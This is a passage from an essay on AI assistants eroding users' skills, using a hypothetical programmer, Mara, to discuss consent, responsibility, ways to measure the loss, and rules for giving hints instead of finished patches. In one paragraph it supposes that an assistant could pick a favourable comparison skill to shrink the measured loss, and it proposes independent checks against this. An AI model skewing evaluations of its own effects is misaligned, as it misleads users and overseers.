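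On the other view, consent removes Mara's complaint but not the harm. A patient who agrees to an operation still has a scar, even if the surgeon did nothing wrong. This view fits Mara's case better, since her agreement made no difference to how many bugs she could fix in the outage. If consent cancelled harm, a developer could avoid causing any just by getting users to sign an agreement. This view also gives the assistant a reason to prefer the less harmful of two designs even after she has agreed to either.

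The best objection to calling a loss of skill a harm when someone has chosen it is that doing so invites paternalism. An assistant instructed to avoid harm might refuse to let people give up skills they no longer want. But that follows only if avoiding harm always comes first, and a person's consent is normally a good reason to let them accept a harm.

Mara's complaint also depends on how much of the drop she agreed to. If she accepted only the 4 points that come with having help, she can still complain about the other 20. If she was offered hints and turned them down because she didn't want to read anything, she consented to all 24. If her manager imposed the assistant on her, she accepted none of the drop, and the year with no assistant is the right baseline for her complaint.

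### Skills that never formed

The colleague who joined Mara's team when the assistant arrived also fixes 50% of the bugs alone. Suppose he could fix 50% when he started and would have reached 70% in a year without the assistant. His rate hasn't fallen since he started, but it is 20 percentage points lower than it would have been without the assistant.

A defender of the assistant would say that it only failed to benefit him, as Alice failed to benefit Bob when she kept her golf clubs. Nobody has to teach everyone they help. Richens and colleagues likewise hold that a passer-by with no duty of care who doesn't treat a patient fails to benefit the patient but doesn't harm them, though not treating them may still be wrong.

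The defence is weaker than it looks because the assistant did the work that would have taught him, which is more than declining to teach. Still, a plumber also takes away a customer's chance to learn plumbing, and few people would call that harm. Whether it is harm depends on what the person could expect. Beckers and colleagues point out that if a golfer had bought his caddie new clubs every season, withholding them one year would plausibly harm the caddie. Similarly, failing to learn to debug is a harm to a junior programmer whose job includes learning it, but at most a withheld benefit to someone who wanted one website repaired.

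It is also harder to notice, because the newcomer has no better earlier score to compare with. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as a "retrospective" harm to a skill the learner already had, and as the most visible way AI can damage training, because scores that once showed competence get worse.

### Moral skills

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014) that technology can also weaken people's moral skills, which she regards as prerequisites for practical wisdom and good character. She discusses automated weapons, new media and social robots. Green applies her idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, arguing that people who delegate moral decisions will get worse at making them unless they take care not to.

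If Vallor is right, such a loss differs in kind from Mara's. Mara can still judge whether she misses her debugging skill after losing it, but someone who gets worse at moral judgement may also get worse at seeing that anything is wrong. Their contentment afterwards would therefore be poor evidence that the trade was a good one. Much of the harm also falls on other people. For example, a manager who lets an assistant decide whom to dismiss may stop noticing when a dismissal is unfair.

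The two kinds of skill overlap. When Mara decides whether a patch is safe enough for a hospital's booking system, she needs technical knowledge to see the risk and moral judgement to decide whether patients should bear it. If she can no longer see the risk, she is unlikely to judge well whether patients should bear it, even if her intentions are good.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which draws on Vallor, takes a more hopeful view. It suggests that a loss of technical skill could become a gain in judgement if people pay attention to virtue and to how their own capacities are changing, but acknowledges there is no sure way to stop people from always delegating the same narrow skill. Vallor also thinks technology could improve moral skills, though she thinks market and cultural forces don't currently favour it. These are philosophical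 arguments, and measuring the size of either effect would require studies of people's moral decisions before and after delegation.

### Who is responsible

Showing that the assistant's help caused a loss doesn't establish who is responsible for it. The assistant acted most directly, but it can't pay compensation and did not design itself. It can tell Mara what happened and change how it helps her, and the rest of the responsibility falls on people and organisations.

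The developer is the obvious candidate for responsibility for the 20-point drop. It chose finished patches as the normal way of helping, and it can compare many users, which Mara can't do. The assistant also keeps a year of logs on Mara and adapts its help to her, so the developer could have noticed how little she was doing alone. The developer might object that toolmakers don't normally answer for how customers use their tools, but that objection fits a calculator better than it fits this assistant.

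The developer might also say that its design is best for users as a whole. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an AI system to read brain scans. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the missed diagnosis with what a human would probably have found, while the hospital wants to compare the death only with other outcomes of the same policy. The hospital's argument is a good reason to keep the system, but not a reason to tell the family that they have lost nothing, because even the best available policy can harm some people.

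The employer is responsible if it controlled the relevant choice. If the assistant came with hints and Mara's manager turned them off to save time, the employer is responsible for most of the 20-point drop. If the manager left the hints on and Mara turned them off, knowing what they were for, she is largely responsible for the drop. If nobody offered hints, it seems wrong to blame her for 600 small choices whose combined effect she could not see.

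These shares do not have to add up to 100%. A developer that built a poor default and an employer that left no time for practice may each have been able to prevent most of the loss. If so, each is responsible for most of it, and neither can reduce its share by blaming the other.

### What the assistant owes Mara if it harmed her

If the assistant harmed Mara, it is obliged to disclose its part in the loss, stop adding to it, and offer to repair it. That is more than it would owe her if her skills had simply declined or if she had chosen to delegate. In the first case it should make up for what she can't do, and in the second it should keep her informed and leave her a way back to doing the work herself.

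The assistant has to disclose the cause of the drop as well as the scores. If it tells Mara only that she fell from 80% to 50%, she could think that she is getting old or was never very good. It should tell her that its finished patches probably contributed, that hints would have preserved more of her skill, and how confident it is in both claims. The developer may not want its product to admit this, which is a reason to decide what the assistant will disclose before any particular user makes a claim.

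Stopping means changing the default from now on. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing each action's effects, including later ones, with what would happen if the agent did nothing at that moment, given the situation it has already created. By this test, the assistant can't excuse the next finished patch by pointing out that Mara is already rusty. It should consider how the patch will affect her skill compared with a hint. It could start adding hints and let her turn them off.

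Repair is the largest thing this reading adds. *AI as Teammate* argues that deskilling is in principle the easiest failure to correct, because the remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. But practice takes time, and if the loss was someone else's fault, Mara shouldn't have to practise in her evenings. Her employer could give her paid hours for it, and the developer could pay for training.

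Based on the figures in the table, the developer owes her help getting from 0.50 back to about 0.70, since she would have lost the rest anyway or accepted its loss in exchange for having help. She should be free to refuse, because compulsory practice would take more of her time. The newcomer has no old skill to restore, so he needs the teaching he missed.

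## How an assistant could test which reading is right

What the assistant owes Mara depends on what she can still do alone, whether she chose to let the skill fade, and how much of the loss its help caused. The assistant can't settle any of this from her logs, because she handed over nearly every bug. To learn more, it has to change something, such as whether its help is available, what the help costs or how much a fix is worth, and see how she responds.

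### Unaided trials with something at stake

The obvious test of ability is to have Mara fix some bugs alone, but her score will also depend on how hard she tries. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2017), Gneezy, List and colleagues measured how much effort can affect scores. They gave 25 questions from an international mathematics test to 447 high-school students in the United States and 280 in Shanghai. Just before the test, a randomly chosen group in each country received cash (an envelope of 25 one-dollar bills in the US) and learned they would lose some of it for every question they didn't get right. These students had no time to prepare, so the money could affect only their effort.

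The American students' scores rose by about 1.4 to 1.6 questions, while scores in Shanghai did not change. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that the Shanghai students were already trying hard. The Americans who stood to lose money attempted more questions and were more likely to get them right, so low effort can lead to wrong answers as well as skipped questions.

Mara's employer could attach a bonus to randomly chosen bugs that she works on unaided, and tell her about each bonus only when she opens the bug. If she fixes 80% of the bugs with a bonus and 50% of the others, she has kept her ability. If she fixes 50% of both, her ability is probably about 50%, as long as the bonus is large enough for her to care. Timing her work on each bug is a poor substitute since, as Gneezy and colleagues point out, someone may rush because they can't do the task, not because they don't want to.

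Twenty bugs would be enough for a rough answer. If the assistant treats 14 or more fixes as a sign that Mara is still at 0.80, it will be wrong about 9% of the time if she is at 0.80 and about 6% of the time if she is at 0.50. Telling 0.80 from 0.70 with similar confidence would take roughly 150 bugs.

The bugs also have to be comparable in difficulty to the ones Mara fixed a year ago. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a method for studying how AI fact-checking tools affect people's own judgement, and warns that a difference in performance between two sets of questions doesn't measure skill loss unless someone has checked that the sets are equally hard. The assistant should also record the order of the bugs, since Mara may improve during the test.

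The gap between Mara's results with and without help is a different quantity, now 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Trattner calls this kind of gap the tool-removal cost and stresses that, despite the name, it measures what the tool adds now, not what the person has lost. The newcomer on Mara's team, who never had the skill, has the same gap.

### Outages as unplanned trials

Outages provide trials of unaided work that nobody has to arrange, and their timing doesn't depend on which bugs are waiting to be fixed. They have also become common. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that the network-testing company Ookla counted 51 days of major disruption to leading AI services in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. A day counted if US users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with a service.

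Most outages are too short to reveal much about one person. On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had disruptions, and according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, each company resolved its problem within two to three hours. Mara meets about 50 of these bugs a month, so she might face one in that time, and she would have good reason to leave a hard one until the service returned. The outage during which she scored 50% must have been unusually long.

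A longer interruption came in spring 2023, when Italy banned ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, became less likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban, then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, but small declines in routine work such as debugging. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that less experienced developers produced more and better work during the ban.

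The ban is weak evidence about lost skill. According to the review, the ban was short, some of the developers may not have used ChatGPT, and others may have got round the ban with a VPN, software that hides a user's location. ChatGPT had also been available for only about four months, which gave hardly anyone time to lose skill. The quick recovery could mean that people found other ways to reach ChatGPT or that they managed without it.

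### How fast the skill comes back

Once the assistant knows that Mara's ability is about 0.50, it can let her practise to find out whether the skill is gone or only hard to reach. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "savings" for the kind of faster relearning seen in the old typing experiments, and concludes that failing to recall something once is not good evidence of permanent loss.

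Suppose the newcomer needs 100 bugs, with feedback on each, to get from 50% to 70%. If Mara gets there in 20, she has probably kept much of what she knew. If she also needs 100, she may be learning it almost from scratch. But Mara may need fewer bugs because she is a better programmer than the newcomer and learns everything faster, so it is fairer to compare her progress with how quickly she learns to fix a class of bugs that is new to her.

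Quick recovery doesn't guarantee that the skill will last. *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* separated two parts of what people learn when they adjust a movement, one that fades quickly and one that persists. Only the part that fades came back faster the second time. Debugging is very different from moving an arm, but the result is a reason to test Mara again some weeks after she recovers.

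Researchers also debate what savings show about forgetting. Relearning should repeat the original learning if the memory has decayed, but work differently if the memory remains and can't be retrieved. Rosiles, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure*, compared gene activity in laboratory animals whose memory was new, forgotten or revived by a reminder, and favoured retrieval failure. For Mara's assistant, the mechanism matters less than how many bugs she has to work through to regain her skill.

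The assistant should also check whether Mara is failing on old material or new. Caddick and colleagues describe a study in which older doctors did worse on certification exam questions where the standard of care had changed in the previous 30 years, but not on questions where it hadn't. The study is old, but the same comparison would work for Mara. If she still fixes 80% of the bugs in code that hasn't changed since last year and fails mostly in the new framework, she has failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one.

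### Varying the stakes and the price

Ability tests don't show whether Mara wanted to give up the skill. In the simple model of delegation, she gains (a − s)V + c − f from handing over a bug, which is the assistant's advantage in success rate times the value of a fix, plus the effort she saves, minus the price of help. When V is 1 and help is free, the gain is 0.4 for both the able Mara, who finds debugging tedious, and the rusty Mara, who has lost the skill and knows it.

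Doubling *V* distinguishes the two readings. The able Mara now gains 2 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the rusty Mara gains 2 × 0.4 + 0 = 0.8, because higher stakes matter more to the Mara who is more likely to fail.

An assistant that only raised the stakes would hardly notice the difference, though, because both Maras already delegate 98% of their bugs and can't go much higher. It needs to make the choice closer to even. The table shows how often each Mara would delegate if her choices were as random as before (σ = 0.1).

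| Price of help | Value of a fix | Able Mara delegates | Rusty Mara delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 0 | 2 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 97% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 73% | 98% |

A price on help doesn't by itself show which reading is right, because it reduces both gains equally. But if help costs 0.4 and the stakes then double, the able Mara keeps about five of every 20 bugs for herself, while the rusty Mara usually keeps none.

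Mara's logs may already include bugs with different stakes, since some affect paying customers and others affect an internal tool that two people use. But important bugs may also be harder or more urgent, so the assistant would have to compare bugs of similar difficulty and urgency, or ask the employer to assign bonuses to bugs at random.

Varying the stakes can't reveal a decline that Mara hasn't noticed. If she is rusty without knowing it and finds debugging tedious, she will respond exactly as she would if she were still skilled, so the assistant has to consider her choices together with trials in which she debugs without help.

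### Comparing her choices with her results

Psychologists who study reminders have a procedure for testing this. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026), participants dragged numbered circles off a screen in order and had to remember to drag a few of them to a particular edge. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each of these circles, or set reminders and earn between 2 and 9. The researchers varied the number of points earned with reminders to find when each person switched between the two.

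Participants chose a method on every trial, but on half of the trials the computer assigned the method regardless of their choice. This let the researchers measure how well people did with each method, not only on the trials where they felt confident. Someone who is right 60% of the time from memory and 100% of the time with reminders should switch to reminders when they are worth 6 points. On average, people without training should have switched at 6.7 points but switched at 5.1, so they gave up points to avoid using their memory.

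The same method would distinguish the two Maras. Suppose Mara earns a full bonus for each bug she fixes alone and a fraction of it for each bug the assistant fixes. Working alone is worth 0.5 to either Mara and the assistant succeeds 90% of the time, so both would start delegating once the fraction passed 0.5/0.9, or 56%. If only success rates mattered, the rusty Mara would still switch at 56%, but the able Mara would wait until 0.8/0.9, or 89%. The 33-point gap shows that something besides her success rate is making the able Mara delegate.

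Ngai and Gilbert call such a gap a bias, but Mara may accept less money because she dislikes the work, which is a good reason. The gap could also come from a lack of confidence, and feedback can help show which explanation is right.

In their experiment, half of the 164 participants predicted their score before each of five practice trials and then learned their actual score. They later gave up about half as many points as the others (0.8 against 1.6). The result held in a second experiment with 416 people, where making predictions without feedback didn't help. An earlier study by Engeler and Gilbert improved people's estimates of their memory without changing how often they used reminders, possibly because it didn't pay them for choosing well.

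Confidence doesn't fully explain how much people use reminders. The review *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* describes a group that researchers had made overconfident with easy practice and positive feedback. The group still used reminders more than was optimal, which suggests that people will also accept a worse result to avoid mental effort.

After the unaided trials, the assistant should therefore tell Mara her results and offer her the same choices again. If she is still at 0.80 and had only lost confidence, she will probably take some of the bugs back. If she keeps delegating at the same prices, tedium is the more likely reason. If she is at 0.50, knows it, and turns down paid time to practise, that is much better evidence than a year of logs that she is content to lose the skill. The assistant should make the offer in a week when her manager has relaxed the deadlines, since otherwise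 her answer may only show that she has no time.

### Comparing a delegated skill with one she kept

Even if the assistant knows what Mara has lost and what she wants, it doesn't know why she lost it. To find out, it needs to estimate how skilled she would be now if she hadn't delegated. One way is to look at her current level in a similar skill that she kept using.

Suppose that a year ago Mara also fixed 80% of another class of bugs, which were about as hard and in the same code, and that she never delegated these. If she now fixes 74% of them, something other than delegation presumably lowered her success rate by 6 points. The loss attributable to delegation is then

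(0.80 − 0.50) − (0.80 − 0.74) = 0.24

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It is correct only if both skills would have changed by the same amount without delegation. The assistant can't observe that, but it can check whether the two skills rose and fell together before Mara started delegating.

The assumption could fail in several ways. Mara may have handed over the bugs she was already finding harder, in which case she would have lost more of that skill anyway and 0.24 is too high. She may have spent the time she saved on the bugs she kept, so that she is better at them than she would otherwise be, which would also make 0.24 too high. Or the two skills may depend on the same knowledge of the code, in which case delegating one class of bugs hurt her at both and 0.24 is too low.

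The estimate is also imprecise because it combines the errors in four success rates. If each rate comes from 50 bugs, the standard error is about 12 points, and the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.48. With 200 bugs per rate, the standard error falls to about 6 points.

With Mara's agreement, a coin toss could decide which of two classes of bug she delegates for the next few months, so that her own choice doesn't bias the comparison. The developer could also randomly give some consenting users finished patches and others hints first, then test everyone without help to estimate the 20 points I earlier attributed to finished patches.

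Trattner sets out a similar trial for fact-checking. One group would use an AI that gives its verdict first, and another would use an AI that shows the evidence and asks for the user's judgement before giving its verdict. A third would practise without AI, and a fourth would do something unrelated. After a week or two, everyone would judge new claims alone.

Trattner uses invented numbers to show why the trial needs both groups without AI. If people score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no extra practice, then practising with AI worked as well as ordinary practice and added 10 points compared with no practice. A trial with only one of these comparisons would show only one of these results. Trattner also warns that failing to find a difference doesn't show there is none, and that such a trial measures an average effect. It could show that finished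 patches lowered users' scores by 20 points on average, but not that they lowered Mara's by 20.

### An experiment that put a price on help

Shang Wu and colleagues combined unaided tests, prices and random assignment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Their 124 participants solved puzzles, using five clues to work out the order of six objects. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes during which some could ask for help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object.

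A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 to 18 cents. One group paid 0.1 points for each request for help, another paid 0.18, and the third had no help available. The cheaper help led to more requests, 6.7 per person compared with 3.3.

The researchers measured performance as the number of objects people placed correctly per minute. From the first phase to the last, this rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This pattern is consistent with help reducing learning, but the evidence is weak. If cheap help made no difference, the group with cheap help would still fall at least this far behind the group without help by chance almost 10% of the time. The evidence that the price affected how often people requested help is only slightly stronger.

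In the final phase, the three groups were about equally accurate but differed in speed. The cheap-help group averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, the expensive-help group 87, and the group without help 92.

Wu and colleagues also checked how well performance in the middle phase predicted performance in the last one. In the last phase, people who had asked for help placed 0.22 fewer objects per minute than predicted, while those who had not asked for help placed 0.15 more. The shortfall is only about 6% of the helped group's final rate of 3.42, but an assistant that judged Mara's ability from work it had helped with would overestimate her in the same way. Its error would probably be much larger, because the assistant fixes the whole bug.

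To estimate ability itself, the researchers used a latent-ability model, which treats ability as a hidden quantity behind both accuracy and speed. Each person starts with ability θ₁, which raises their accuracy and lowers the logarithm of their response time, with some random error in each. Their ability then changes by δ, so that their final ability is θ₃ = θ₁ + δ. The model assumes

δ = α₀ + α₁θ₁ + α₂ × solo share + random variation

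Solo share is the fraction of their time on each puzzle that a person worked before first asking for help, averaged over the middle phase. Someone who never asked has a solo share of 1.

The average gain, α₀, was 0.67 on a scale where initial abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. People who started with less ability gained more. The coefficient on solo share, α₂, was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246. A person whose solo share was one standard deviation above average therefore gained about a fifth more than the average person. Replacing solo share with the number of requests gave a coefficient of almost exactly zero (0.0004, with an interval from −0.122 to 0.124).

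Asking for help may do no harm as long as people think first, but the experiment can't establish this. The researchers randomly assigned the price of help, not how long people worked alone, and people who enjoy puzzles might both work longer before asking and learn more. The interval for solo share barely excludes zero. When the researchers added the price groups to the model, the coefficient fell to 0.114 and its interval included zero (−0.017 to 0.245). The model with solo share was also only slightly better than the others at predicting the results of people whose data weren't used to fit it.

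The model also can't separate ability from effort, because it counts anyone who slows down as less able. The slower people in the group with easy access to help may have learned less or felt less urgency.

Nearly everyone in the experiment improved, including those who used help. Help, if it had any effect, reduced how much they learned in about an hour, and nobody had an old skill to lose. Mara's assistant could still use the model's structure. It could estimate her ability from unaided work before and after a period of delegation, let δ be negative, and include how long she works on a bug before handing it over.

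### What the tests cost

Unaided trials leave some bugs unfixed. If Mara's unaided success rate is 0.80, she will fail to fix about four of 20 bugs, two more than the assistant would. If it is 0.50, she will fail to fix about ten, eight more than the assistant would. The test therefore does more harm if she has lost the skill. The assistant can reduce the harm by taking over any bug she fails to fix. The customer then waits longer but still gets a fix.

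Trials also take away help that people want. Liu and colleagues removed the assistant without warning. That was tolerable for people solving fraction problems in an experiment, but it would not be for a programmer with customers waiting. Ngai and Gilbert told participants in advance that the computer would sometimes override their choice. Mara could similarly agree to trials in advance, for example by working on one bug a day without help for a month, with the right to refuse any bug. The assistant shouldn't count refusals as failures, but if she refuses the hard bugs, her score will be too high.

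Payment can make consent easier to get. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and randomly assigned them to abstain for one day or two weeks. The study was about loneliness, not skill, but it shows that withdrawing help with people's consent is practical. However, it excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 a week, and these may be the people who depend on AI most. METR had the same difficulty with developers who wouldn't work without AI. If Mara refused a trial, that would show only that she valued the help more than the payment.

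An assistant can run some checks without withholding help. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants finished a work task, some of them with AI, and then answered paid questions without it. For one question, they had to summarise the root cause of the problem as if their boss had just asked about it. Mara's assistant could fix a bug and then ask her to explain what had gone wrong. This would take her a minute or two and test her understanding of the fault, but it wouldn't test whether she could have found it.

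The assistant could also look at how she uses it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations from two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 participants. People later did better on their own if the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had supplied the next move. These are correlations, and weaker players may have been more likely to ask for the next move.

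These tests require the assistant to watch Mara more closely than helping her requires. To calculate her solo share, it has to record how long she looks at each bug before asking, and an employer could use such records to rank its staff. She may also behave differently if she knows the assistant is studying her. This matters little for a test of ability, which is meant to measure her best effort, but it could distort a test of her preferences. The assistant could limit the intrusion by keeping only the totals.

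The developer also has an interest in the result. If the assistant chooses the comparison skill, it could pick one that fell from 0.80 to 0.65, which would shrink the loss attributable to delegation from 0.24 to 0.15. Someone should therefore choose the comparison skill, the number of bugs and the test date before any results come in, as Ngai and Gilbert did when they preregistered their analysis plans. Automated checks or a colleague, not the assistant, should decide whether each of Mara's fixes works, and she should get the raw counts so that someone else can check the calculation. The assistant should also keep its help the same until the trial ends, because if it lowered its estimate halfway through and began to help more, it would change the ability it was trying to measure.

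## What an assistant should do while it is unsure

Tests like these could take weeks, and Mara keeps running into bugs in the meantime. The assistant has to decide whether to give her finished patches, ask her what she wants, or start with hints. It can decide before it knows which reading is right, as long as it has a rough idea of how likely she is to mind losing the skill.

### A rule for choosing between patches, questions and hints

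Let *p* be the probability that the loss is unwanted, meaning that Mara would not accept it if she knew how large it was. In the other case, she has made an informed choice to let the skill go. The table gives illustrative numbers for how bad each action would be in each case.

| Action | Choice informed | Loss unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 0 | 10 |
| Ask first | 1 | 4 |
| Give hints first | 4 | 2 |

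Doing the task for her does no harm if she wants finished patches, but it does a lot if it wears away a skill she would rather keep. Asking her takes a little of her attention, and it still carries a penalty of 4 if she doesn't want to lose the skill, because she may answer in a hurry or misjudge her own ability. Giving hints wastes her time if she has already made an informed choice. If she hasn't, hints protect most of the skill but slow her down.

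Weighting each cost by its probability gives the expected cost of each action:

do the task: 10p

ask first: (1 − p) + 4p = 1 + 3p

give hints first: 4(1 − p) + 2p = 4 − 2p

Doing the task has a lower loss than asking if 10p < 1 + 3p, or *p* < 1/7. Asking has a lower loss than giving hints if 1 + 3p < 4 − 2p, or *p* < 0.6. The assistant should therefore do the task when *p* is below 1/7, ask when it is between 1/7 and 0.6, and give hints when it is higher. Since asking is best over a wide range, a rough estimate of *p* is often enough.

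Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a rule of this form in LookOut, a program that estimated from an email how likely its reader was to want to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was middling, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment when it was high.

Mara's case differs from LookOut's because a single patch barely harms her skill. If the assistant applied the rule to each patch separately, it would never ask, so it should apply the rule to a longer period, such as the next month's bugs.

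Weighing the harms this way also makes sense only if practice would help Mara. If she had a lasting impairment, the assistant should do the task even if she hates having lost the ability.

### How the thresholds move

The right thresholds depend on who needs the skill and when. The table shows three variations.

| Situation | Do the task | Ask first | Give hints first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | p below 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.60 | above 0.60 |
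| An unwanted loss costs twice as much | p below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.43 | above 0.43 |
| Other people also need her skill | never | below 0.40 | above 0.40 |
| The bug is urgent | p below 0.57 | above 0.57 | never |

The second row doubles every penalty in the "loss unwanted" column, which might be reasonable if outages were common and Mara often had to work alone.

In the third row, other people are harmed whether or not Mara chose to let the skill go. Suppose she is the only person on call for the hospital's booking system. If finished patches add 5 to the harm in both columns, asking adds 2 and hints add 1, then asking is always better than silently doing the task. Even certainty that Mara is content to lose the skill would not justify silently doing the task, because the patients haven't agreed to bear the harm.

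Checking the assistant's work has a similar effect. Suppose Mara catches bad patches at the same rate as she fixes bugs. If the assistant gets 60 of the year's 600 bugs wrong, she would miss 12 bad patches at her old skill level and 30 at her new one. The extra 18 would harm customers whatever she had chosen. If the assistant got only six wrong, the difference would be about two. Better assistants therefore weaken this reason for keeping the skill, though people may also be more tempted to stop checking their work.

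An urgent bug moves the thresholds the other way. If a customer's system is down, the delay might add 3 to the penalty for asking and 10 to the penalty for giving hints. The assistant should then usually fix the bug and ask about practice when there is less urgency. Horvitz also made LookOut's timing depend on the user's attention, so it waited longer before offering help with a long message because people wanted time to read it first.

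### A school trial of hints

The most direct evidence on giving hints instead of answers comes from a field experiment reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The experiment involved nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey and covered about 15% of one semester's mathematics curriculum in three grades. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

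In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on problems, and then they took an exam with no books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their books and notes, with a plain chat interface to GPT-4 ("GPT Base"), or with a version designed to protect learning ("GPT Tutor"). GPT Tutor's prompt included the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, along with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

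| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base, difference | +0.14 (48%) | −0.05 (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor, difference | +0.36 (127%) | −0.004 (−1%) |

GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and avoided most or all of the harm, but students learned no more than they would have from their books. The 95% interval for its effect on exam scores runs from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%, so modest harm is still possible.

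Bastani and colleagues conclude that the problem was mainly that students used GPT Base as a crutch, not that its mistakes misled them. Students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Where it made more logical errors, students did much worse on the practice problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem.

The trial can't show that withholding answers was enough on its own, because GPT Tutor also had the solutions and the teachers' advice. Mara's assistant could imitate this by fixing a bug privately before giving her a hint, but if its fix was wrong, the hint would mislead her. The students were also practising material they had recently been taught, so the exam measured how much they learned from practice, not whether hints would preserve a skill someone has had for years.

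The students misjudged their own learning, so an assistant should be careful about relying on questions. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. If Mara is equally mistaken about herself, she will often answer confidently when asked what she wants, but her answer will rest on a wrong idea of what she can do. The assistant should show her the two scores before it asks.

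### Delays and feedback

An assistant could also make people wait for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* suggests delaying help or encouraging a first attempt, though its experiment with logic puzzles tested neither. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested a delay in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* and found no advantage in it. They gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some only after ten minutes, and some not at all.

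On a test without the text or the tutor, students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who never had it. Those who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.13 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that waiting would help. The difference between the two tutor groups is also uncertain (p = 0.066), so the study is better evidence that waiting has no large benefit than that it does harm.

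This result probably differs from the Turkish one because the AI replaced less of the students' work. The economics students could ask about a text that they still had to read and understand, while GPT Base could do the whole exercise for a student. If the assistant explains an unfamiliar part of the code to Mara, that may be harmless, or even good for her skill, in cases where writing the patch for her would not be.

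An assistant can instead give people feedback on how they use it, without withholding any help. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports an experiment in which people practised fractions with an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers on request. After each problem, some participants saw a short note on how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help. The 704 participants included a group without AI.

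The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer, and raised the odds of solving a problem in the later unaided test by about 50%. The two groups with feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, and the two AI groups without it solved about 60%. The points, which had no cash value, had no detectable effect. Like the school trial, the experiment tested people immediately after practice, but it suggests that Mara's assistant could do some good by showing her how much she had delegated and leaving the decision to her.

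### Steering people towards what they can learn

If Mara does agree to practise, the assistant has to choose suitable bugs. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, developed a method for a similar problem in driving, where a person and an AI share control of a car. The method steers the driver towards situations that they are likely to learn from. It estimates how much can be learned in a situation as

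learnability = expected result with help − expected result alone

A situation scores low on learnability if the driver already manages it alone, or if even help makes little difference. The planner scores several short routes ahead on both learnability and performance, and starts along the best one. It also gives the driver more control where learnability is high.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this on 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half drove a race track and half practised parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with the new method, ten with ordinary shared control, and ten alone. Everyone drove unaided before and after the practice.

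On the track, people who practised with the method improved their lap times about five times as much as those with ordinary shared control, and had about half as many collisions during practice as those who practised alone. The people who practised alone improved their lap times most of all, but improved less in smoothness and in how closely they followed an expert's route. In parking, the method's clearest advantage came when the car started at an angle that people had not practised, where the improvement was more than seven times that under ordinary shared control. Ratios like these can look impressive when the comparison group has hardly improved.

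The study suggests help can be safer than solo practice without removing most of the learning. It doesn't show that the method prevents skill loss, because the participants were mostly learning something new and nobody retested them later.

Srivastava and colleagues mention coding as a possible extension, with the assistant supplying a token, a line or a function. Their method would have to be changed to compare Mara's success alone with her success after a hint. If "with help" meant a finished patch, the highest score would go to bugs that the assistant always fixes and Mara never could, and she may learn nothing from those. If a hint raises her chance of success from 95% to 98% on easy bugs, from 40% to 75% on middling ones, and from 2% to 5% on the hardest, the assistant should leave the middling bugs for her.

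### The proposal to do 20% of tasks unaided

The assistant also has to suggest how much practice is enough. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, recommend that people do 20% of their tasks without AI, equivalent to one day in a five-day week. They claim that this preserves 92% more capability than having no such rule.

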